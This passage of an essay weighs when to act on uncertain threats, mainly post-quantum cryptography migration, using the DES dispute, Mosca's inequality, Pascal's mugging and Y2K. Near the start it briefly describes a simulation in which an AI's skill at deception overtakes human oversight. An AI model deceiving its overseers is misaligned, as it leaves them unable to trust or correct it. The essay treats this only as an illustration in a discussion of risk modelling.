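Some people ask for less than a demonstration. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that after some twenty years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a proper model of how AI might destroy humanity. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* describes him as challenging the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others with similar fears to supply one. He could not reasonably ask for a demonstration of extinction, but he wanted assumptions set out clearly enough for other people to argue with them. He had made a similar complaint on his blog about a paper claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) quotes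 him as saying he could not understand why that paper's author saw "so much force in his own paper".

Some people replied that models already existed, such as Ajeya Cotra's of when computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI and Tom Davidson's of how quickly AI will improve around that point. Both are serious work, but they are mostly about timing, and Cowen was asking about catastrophe. The blogger Rohit Krishnan had multiplied a series of probabilities, in the style of the Drake equation for the number of alien civilizations. Someone else wrote a small simulation in which people's control over AI improves for a while, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception overtakes human oversight. By that person's account, Cowen agreed that it was interesting but not evidence.

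A better reply to the demand for proof was that different parts of a question need different methods. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion very well. Nobody has an equation for whether a particular government will decide to build a bomb, yet people still take nuclear war seriously.

The DES dispute gives Cowen some support. Diffie and Hellman had specified a million chips at a given price and speed, so their opponents had to say which numbers they rejected, and a vague quarrel about whether DES was safe narrowed to one about what a chip would cost. People could ask a manufacturer about the chip, but nobody can look up the chance that an advanced AI will deceive the people overseeing it. A model built on guesses mostly shows readers where the guesses are, which is useful but less than Cowen seemed to want.

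Cowen's challenge also led to a betting market on whether he would publicly acknowledge, by 15 October 2023, that somebody had developed such a model. The deadline made the question easy to settle, but only Cowen could say whether anyone had succeeded. A demand for proof is much fairer if someone other than the person making it can tell when it has been met.

### Matching the action to the evidence

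It is reasonable to withhold belief until the evidence is strong, however long that takes, but not to put off all preparation until then. If the person in charge of a bank's encryption waits ten years for proof, they have in effect decided to keep the existing encryption for those ten years. It makes more sense to take cheap steps while the evidence is weak and expensive ones once it is strong.

| Evidence | Reasonable response | In the DES dispute |
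|---|---|---|
| Somebody explains how the attack would work | list where the system is in use | 1975: try every key |
| A cost estimate for keys of real size | keep the system out of new products meant to last | 1976–77: $20 million to $200 million |
| A successful test on a smaller scale | move the secrets that must last longest | by early 1997: searches of 40-bit keys |
| Independent experts confirm the estimate | set a date for replacing the system everywhere | 1996: seven cryptographers' joint report |
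| A public break of a real key | stop using the system as fast as possible | 1997: volunteers; 1998: EFF |

The evidence won't always arrive in this order, and the strength of some of it depends on the case. A small-scale test is very strong evidence when people know how the work grows. Each extra bit doubles the number of DES keys, and the chips in a search machine don't need to communicate, so the workshops could have learned nearly everything about the speed of a million chips by testing one. The first workshop estimated that developing that chip would cost about $1 million. For that price, Tuchman's opponents and supporters could have settled whether testing a key took one microsecond or, as some of the engineers believed, forty. Yan's factoring method is the opposite case, because its success on a 48-bit number was almost no guide to larger ones.

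It is often reasonable to ask for a demonstration, as long as it is the smallest one that would settle the dispute. Sometimes no machine needs to be built. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1994) gave a detailed design that used only mature technology, so that readers wouldn't have to trust his guesses about the future. Anyone who understood electronics could check it part by part. After that, a working machine could add little to the case that DES was too weak, though it plainly did more to persuade the public.

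Any action taken before there is proof or a demonstration has to be cheap, or anybody with a half-plausible idea could make every bank spend heavily. For example, a company can list where it uses each kind of encryption, which is useful even if the warning turns out to be false. A claim like Gerck's, which came with no method that others could examine, doesn't justify even making that list.

Steps taken before there is proof should also be easy to undo, or they will pile up like the precautions Herley describes. A company that put off buying lattice-based products when Chen's paper appeared could have gone ahead eight days later with almost nothing lost, while one that had cancelled its whole migration would have had to start again. It helps to write down, when taking each step, what would justify reversing it.

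## When is it worth acting on a small probability?

It is worth a bank paying to remove an unlikely threat if it expects the payment to save more than it costs. Homeowners, too, buy insurance without expecting a fire. How high the probability must be depends on the sums involved and on what the bank would lose by deciding later.

### A rule for now or never

Suppose a migration costs C, a successful attack would cost L, and migrating would avert a fraction r of that loss. If the attack has probability p, migrating saves p × r × L on average. The bank should act when this is more than C, which means when

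p > C / (r × L)

In a hypothetical example, migrating would cost a bank $10 million and an attack would cost it $500 million. Migrating would avert only 80 percent of that loss, or $400 million, because adversaries have already recorded some data. Migrating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10/400, or 2.5 percent. A bank that puts the chance at 5 percent should migrate, even though it doesn't expect an attack.

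The rule is hard to follow because the threat usually doesn't occur, so the spending looks wasted. If twenty managers each correctly spent $10 million to protect against an independent 5 percent risk, about nineteen of them would never face the threat.

A low threshold for acting also makes it unnecessary to settle some disagreements about the probability. Forecasts of the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2035 range from under 5 percent to about 50 percent, and a bank with a threshold of 2.5 percent would act on almost all of them.

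### What a year's wait is worth

The bank can usually also wait. Suppose everybody will know in a year whether the threat is real. If it is, the emergency migration and the year's exposure will together cost the bank $80 million. If it isn't, the bank will spend nothing. If p is the probability that the threat is real, waiting costs p × $80 million on average, while migrating now costs $10 million either way. The two are equal when p is 10/80, so migrating now is cheaper on average only if p is above 12.5 percent.

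The table gives the average cost of each choice. It leaves out the $100 million that a real attack would cost in every case.

| Chance that the threat is real | Migrate now | Wait a year, then decide | Never migrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $0.8 million | $4 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| 12.5% | $10 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $16 million | $80 million |

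At 5 percent, migrating now is better than never migrating, but waiting is better than either. The 2.5 percent threshold applies only if the bank must migrate now or never, because it compares the price of migrating with the whole $400 million. A bank that can still migrate next year risks much less by waiting.

The 12.5 percent threshold applies only if the question will be settled within the year. Waiting worked well with Chen's lattice paper, which other researchers refuted in eight days. But a year from now, experts will probably still be unsure when a quantum computer will arrive. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that somebody builds one. A bank that compared 3 percent with 12.5 percent every January would always wait. Over ten years, it would have a 26 percent chance of having to pay the $80 million. That is an average cost of $21 million, and the only benefit is not spending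 $10 million sooner.

To keep the cost of waiting to $80 million, the bank must also learn of a real threat before the attack. If one real threat in four goes unnoticed until the attack, the bank loses the full $400 million in those cases, and the average cost of waiting when the threat is real rises to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 400 = $160 million. The threshold for acting then falls to about 6 percent.

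### Secrets that leak in the meantime

Waiting is worth least when adversaries are recording encrypted messages to read later, because migrating next year can't protect messages recorded this year. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, cites Baradziej's observation that delay normally preserves the benefit of acting, but that the benefit shrinks over time when messages are being intercepted.

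The usual rule for such data comes from Michele Mosca, one of the two organizers of the Quantum Threat Timeline. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time must migrate sooner than others. His slides for a 2017 talk, *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, give the reasoning as an inequality. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take, and Z the number of years until the present encryption collapses. Then the owner should worry if

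X + Y > Z

The last message under the old encryption is sent in year Y and must stay secret until year X + Y. If the encryption is broken before then, somebody can read the message while it still matters.

The rule gives opposite answers for the two kinds of data that Bellovin contrasts, state secrets that must be kept for 75 years and old shopping records. On SMBlog, he warns ordinary readers that the NSA's "threat model is probably not your threat model". Suppose the collapse is 15 years away. If the agency needs 10 years to migrate, its sum is 75 + 10 = 85, well over 15. Even if it could migrate immediately, the sum would be 75, so some messages that adversaries have already recorded would become readable while they still need to be secret. If a shop's records matter for 2 years and its migration takes 5, its sum is 7, which is less than 15, so its customers' old orders are safe.

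The shop still has to finish migrating before the collapse, because a forger could impersonate it afterward. Mosca treats this as a separate danger in his slides, warning that if migration takes longer than the time left before the collapse (Y > Z), systems will fail and there will be "no quick fix".

Mosca's inequality needs a single date for the collapse, which nobody has. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on measuring cryptographic security, replaces the date with a probability. The best policy is then to migrate once the probability passes a threshold, a rule that reduces to Mosca's inequality if the dates are certain. The paper also calculates that a single 2035 deadline, allowing three years for the migration, leaves about an 18 percent chance of exposure for data that must stay secret for 5 years and about an 83 percent chance for data that must stay secret for 30. The paper assumes that a quantum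 computer will arrive later than most of Mosca and Piani's experts expect, so 18 percent may be too low. But the difference between the two figures is a good argument against giving all data the same deadline.

Mosca's inequality also leaves out how much the data is worth and whether anybody is recording it. Sources disagree about what makes recording difficult. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), from the White House budget office, says that the high price of storage and the difficulty of guessing which encrypted traffic is valuable help protect against it. Shaw cites researchers who argue that storage is cheap and that an adversary's main difficulty is getting access to the traffic.

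Shaw's own method estimates the cost of each year of delay by multiplying, roughly, the value of the sensitive data sent that year by the share an adversary can record and by the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data still matters. Suppose a hospital sends records worth $2 million a year, an adversary can record half of them, and that chance is 60 percent. Each year of delay costs $2 million × 0.5 × 0.6 = $0.6 million. At 5 percent interest, putting off a $10 million migration for a year saves $0.5 million, so the hospital should start now.

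Shaw applied the method to four public software systems. In a national identity system, the data packets sent from enrolment centres rose from sixth priority to first when the quantum threat was included, because they must stay secret for 50 years. The quantum threat added about $800,000 to their yearly cost of delay, compared with $10,000 from ordinary attacks. In a demonstration web shop, ordinary attacks remained the larger threat to all seven kinds of data. Shaw's inputs were assumptions based on public documents, so the dollar figures are only illustrations.

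One of Shaw's findings is still useful. The value of the data and the amount of new data each year explained 73 to 91 percent of the uncertainty in the quantum estimates, while the arrival date of the quantum computer explained only 3 to 17 percent. A data owner may therefore learn more from working out what its records are worth than from reading another forecast of when the computer will arrive.

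### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The threshold C / (r × L) shrinks towards zero as L grows, so anyone who can make the loss sound large enough can justify any expense. *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates this problem. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an average gain of 100 days, which is more than the one day he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

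Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and wrote that he had no satisfactory resolution. Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve it, but a bank doesn't need a resolution because its own losses are limited. Suppose a salesman says that a collapse of encryption would cost the world $100 trillion, so even one chance in ten million justifies a $10 million purchase. The purchase would avert only the bank's own loss of $400 million, so at those odds it is worth $40 to the bank.

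Nobody can tell a chance of one in ten million from one in ten billion. If a decision depends on the difference, the bank is relying on whoever chose the number. The bank could just as easily imagine a one-in-ten-million chance that the salesman's product will itself ruin the bank.

A 5 percent risk still deserves attention. People insure their houses against much smaller chances, and if they dismissed every unlikely danger as a Pascal's mugging, they would have no reason to buy fire insurance.

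Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, makes a related complaint about people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He calls this "only half of the cost-benefit equation" and points out that it can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a country might run out of electricity. In cryptography, somebody who thinks this way will rush from RSA to lattices or stay with RSA, depending on which they imagine failing. The worst case is still useful for estimating L, as long as the bank also estimates p.

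### Precautions carry risks too

Some people would rather not estimate p, and appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a well-known example of each. The weak one, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The strong one, from the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

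The weak version fits the threshold rule well, since a measure is cost-effective if it saves more than it costs. Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts that even a low risk can justify spending. He objects to the strong version, which he says "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so anyone who applied the principle consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

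Cryptography is a clear case of his objection. Nobody can prove that RSA or the lattice schemes are secure, so a strict burden of proof would rule out both, along with sending the data unencrypted.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version has the important benefit of pushing firms to investigate the risks they create. That is a fair point about chemicals that their makers would otherwise not test. NIST's open competition did something similar for encryption by inviting everybody to attack the candidates. But surviving those attacks did not prove a scheme secure, so NIST still had to weigh the risks when choosing among the survivors.

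In *Better secure than sorry?*, the philosopher Eline de Jong applies the precautionary principle to quantum computers. De Jong uses Stephen Gardiner's version, which has three conditions: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and some outcomes are unacceptable. De Jong recognizes that a bank can act too early, by paying to prepare for a threat that never arrives or to adopt standards that soon become obsolete. De Jong still concludes that precaution is defensible, because the cost of migrating would be acceptable if a quantum computer came, while a collapse of security would never be acceptable.

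This argument compares the best case for migrating with the worst case for waiting. If no quantum computer came, whether the cost of migrating was acceptable would depend on its size, and de Jong wrote that no solid estimates were available. The probabilities are also more reliable than Gardiner's first condition allows. Mosca and Piani's experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 28 to 49 percent on average. That range is wide, but all of it is well above a threshold of 2.5 percent. The conclusion about migrating is probably right, but the threshold rule supports it better than this argument does.

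### What migrating costs

OMB estimated in 2024 that moving the US government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. It called this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, and it excluded national security systems. With a 30 percent chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2035, spending $7.1 billion is worthwhile if it would prevent such a computer from causing more than about $24 billion in losses. As before, this assumes that the government must either move its systems now or never move them.

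Good estimates of migration costs for companies are scarce. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that an organization spending $1 billion a year on computing could migrate for about $25 million if it started immediately, but might pay $50 million if it delayed until 2035. Consultancies earn money from such projects, so the figures deserve some caution. Even if they are right, a doubling over ten years is a rise of about 7 percent a year. A company that can earn 7 percent on its money elsewhere would save nothing by paying early, so the case for starting now rests mainly on the risk of an attack.

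The cheapest time to migrate is when the bank is replacing its equipment anyway. In June 2026, Vought told US agencies to build the new methods into planned hardware replacements and moves to the cloud (*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). If $6 million of the invented bank's $10 million is for machines it would soon replace anyway, migrating at that point adds only $4 million, and the now-or-never threshold falls from 2.5 percent to 1 percent. But Matishak and Martin quote an NSA warning that organizations that leave post-quantum protection out of new purchases may later need "costly hardware replacement".

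Rushing a migration can make it far more expensive, and Soghoian adds that it can take important systems out of service. He also cites Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, who thinks people are reading too much into the warnings of December 2026. Joyce describes the migration as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Mosca had already predicted in his 2017 slides that rushing would be expensive and disruptive and would produce vulnerable software.

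The danger of rushing is a reason not to panic now, but also a reason to start early, because a bank that waits for a confirmed attack will have to rush. Past changes of encryption have been slow. According to *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*, the move from DES to AES took 16 years. An owner can shorten Y, the migration time in Mosca's inequality, somewhat by working faster, but starting sooner is usually cheaper.

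### The disputed lesson of Y2K

Soghoian compares a hurried migration to doing the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing. Y2K was the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent much of the late 1990s fixing this, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

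No one knows exactly what the Y2K repairs cost. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put worldwide spending at $200 billion, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion.

Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said the American spending on the problem was "very much worth it". Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* lists some failures that still occurred, including late Medicare payments, trouble with emergency calls in some cities and a degraded spy satellite. These failures show that the bug was real, but they don't show how much worse things would have been without the repairs.

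In a country that made Y2K repairs, we would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs worked or were never needed, so a quiet one is almost no evidence either way. Countries that did little are more informative. In *Y2K Aftermath*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that poor information about other countries had contributed to the wrong predictions.

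Before 2000, the economist John Quiggin argued that most organizations should fix Y2K problems as they appeared. In *Y2K*, he counts the quiet New Year in unprepared countries, schools and small businesses as support for that view, and notes that a US report also judged this "fix on failure" approach to have been right for small businesses. But The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software companies sent their repairs all over the world, so people who had done nothing received them too.

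Both explanations are probably partly true. Quiggin agrees that critical systems which depended on exact dates needed repair, so the dispute is over whether offices needed to go as far as checking their microwave ovens. He and Slate point out that hardly anybody studied the question properly afterwards, so governments are now planning another very large upgrade without knowing how much of the last one was necessary.

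Waiting to fix things until they fail works when the failure is visible and somebody can undo it. A company can correct a bill dated 1900 the next morning, but nobody can make a stolen medical record secret again, and its owner may never learn that somebody has read it. Y2K also had a fixed date and no attacker. Quiggin's approach would be a mistake for a hospital, but it may still be reasonable for a small shop with short-lived records if its suppliers can send it an update quickly.

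### Keeping the old method as well

Migrating has its own risk, because new schemes can fail, as Rainbow and SIKE did. A bank can reduce this risk with a hybrid, which uses an old method and a new one together.

Vought's memo explains how a hybrid works. When two computers set up a connection, they agree on one secret by the old method and another by the new one, and combine them to make the key that encrypts the data. An attacker needs both secrets to work out the key. For signatures, the sender signs the document with both methods, and the receiver accepts it only if both signatures are valid. Somebody who had added SIKE to elliptic curves in early 2022, rather than replacing them, would have been no worse off when SIKE failed.

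Suppose the old method has a 30 percent chance of failing over ten years, mainly because of quantum computers, and the new method has a 5 percent chance of failing over the same period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1.5 percent.

| Choice | Chance of losing protection within ten years |
|---|---|
| Old method only | 30% |
| New method only | 5% |
| Hybrid | 1.5% |

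Most of the improvement comes from adding the new method. Keeping the old one lowers the chance by a further 3.5 points, which is worth up to $14 million to a bank with $400 million at stake. That estimate is probably too high because the two methods may not fail independently. An AI system that learned to attack one might also be good at attacking the other.

A hybrid is also harder to build. Vought lets agencies use one but calls it an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells them to weigh the disadvantages first. If the extra complexity created a 4 percent chance of a serious software flaw, the hybrid would be slightly worse than the new method alone. For ordinary web connections this risk should be small, because specialists write and test the software once and millions of people use it. A company that builds its own hybrid for unusual equipment has more reason to hesitate.

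The old method adds the most protection in the next few years, while the lattice schemes are least tested and no quantum computer can break elliptic curves. Once a quantum computer can break them, owners can drop the old method.

### Steps that are cheap under every forecast

Some preparations are worth making whether the threat turns out to be a quantum computer, a new piece of mathematics or nothing at all. For ordinary users, they are simple. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises people to keep their software up to date, so that they get better encryption as soon as it is available, and to use unique passwords and two-factor authentication.

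Organizations can make their systems easier to change. Vought recommends that engineers keep the choice of encryption method in a settings file rather than in the program, so that an administrator can switch methods without waiting for new software. For systems that can't move to post-quantum methods yet, Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests established algorithms with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Longer RSA keys would help against a modest improvement in factoring, but not for long against a quantum computer.

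An owner can also reduce X in Mosca's inequality, the length of time its data must stay secret. For example, a shop can stop collecting its customers' dates of birth, which costs almost nothing and leaves it with less long-lived data to protect.

The most useful step for a large organization is to inventory the cryptography it uses. Vought's plan for US agencies begins with this inventory in 2026 and 2027, before any large-scale migration. OMB warns that automated tools miss some of it, so agencies must also search by hand every year. Some old machines lack the memory or speed for post-quantum methods, and one machine that can't switch may prevent the systems connected to it from switching.

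Suppose an inventory costs the invented bank $200,000 and would cut the cost of an emergency migration from $80 million to $60 million, because engineers wouldn't have to find every system first. By the same rule, the inventory is worth doing if the chance of an emergency is above $200,000 divided by $20 million, or 1 percent. The bank could also use the inventory to find the systems it had to change if the lattice schemes failed instead.
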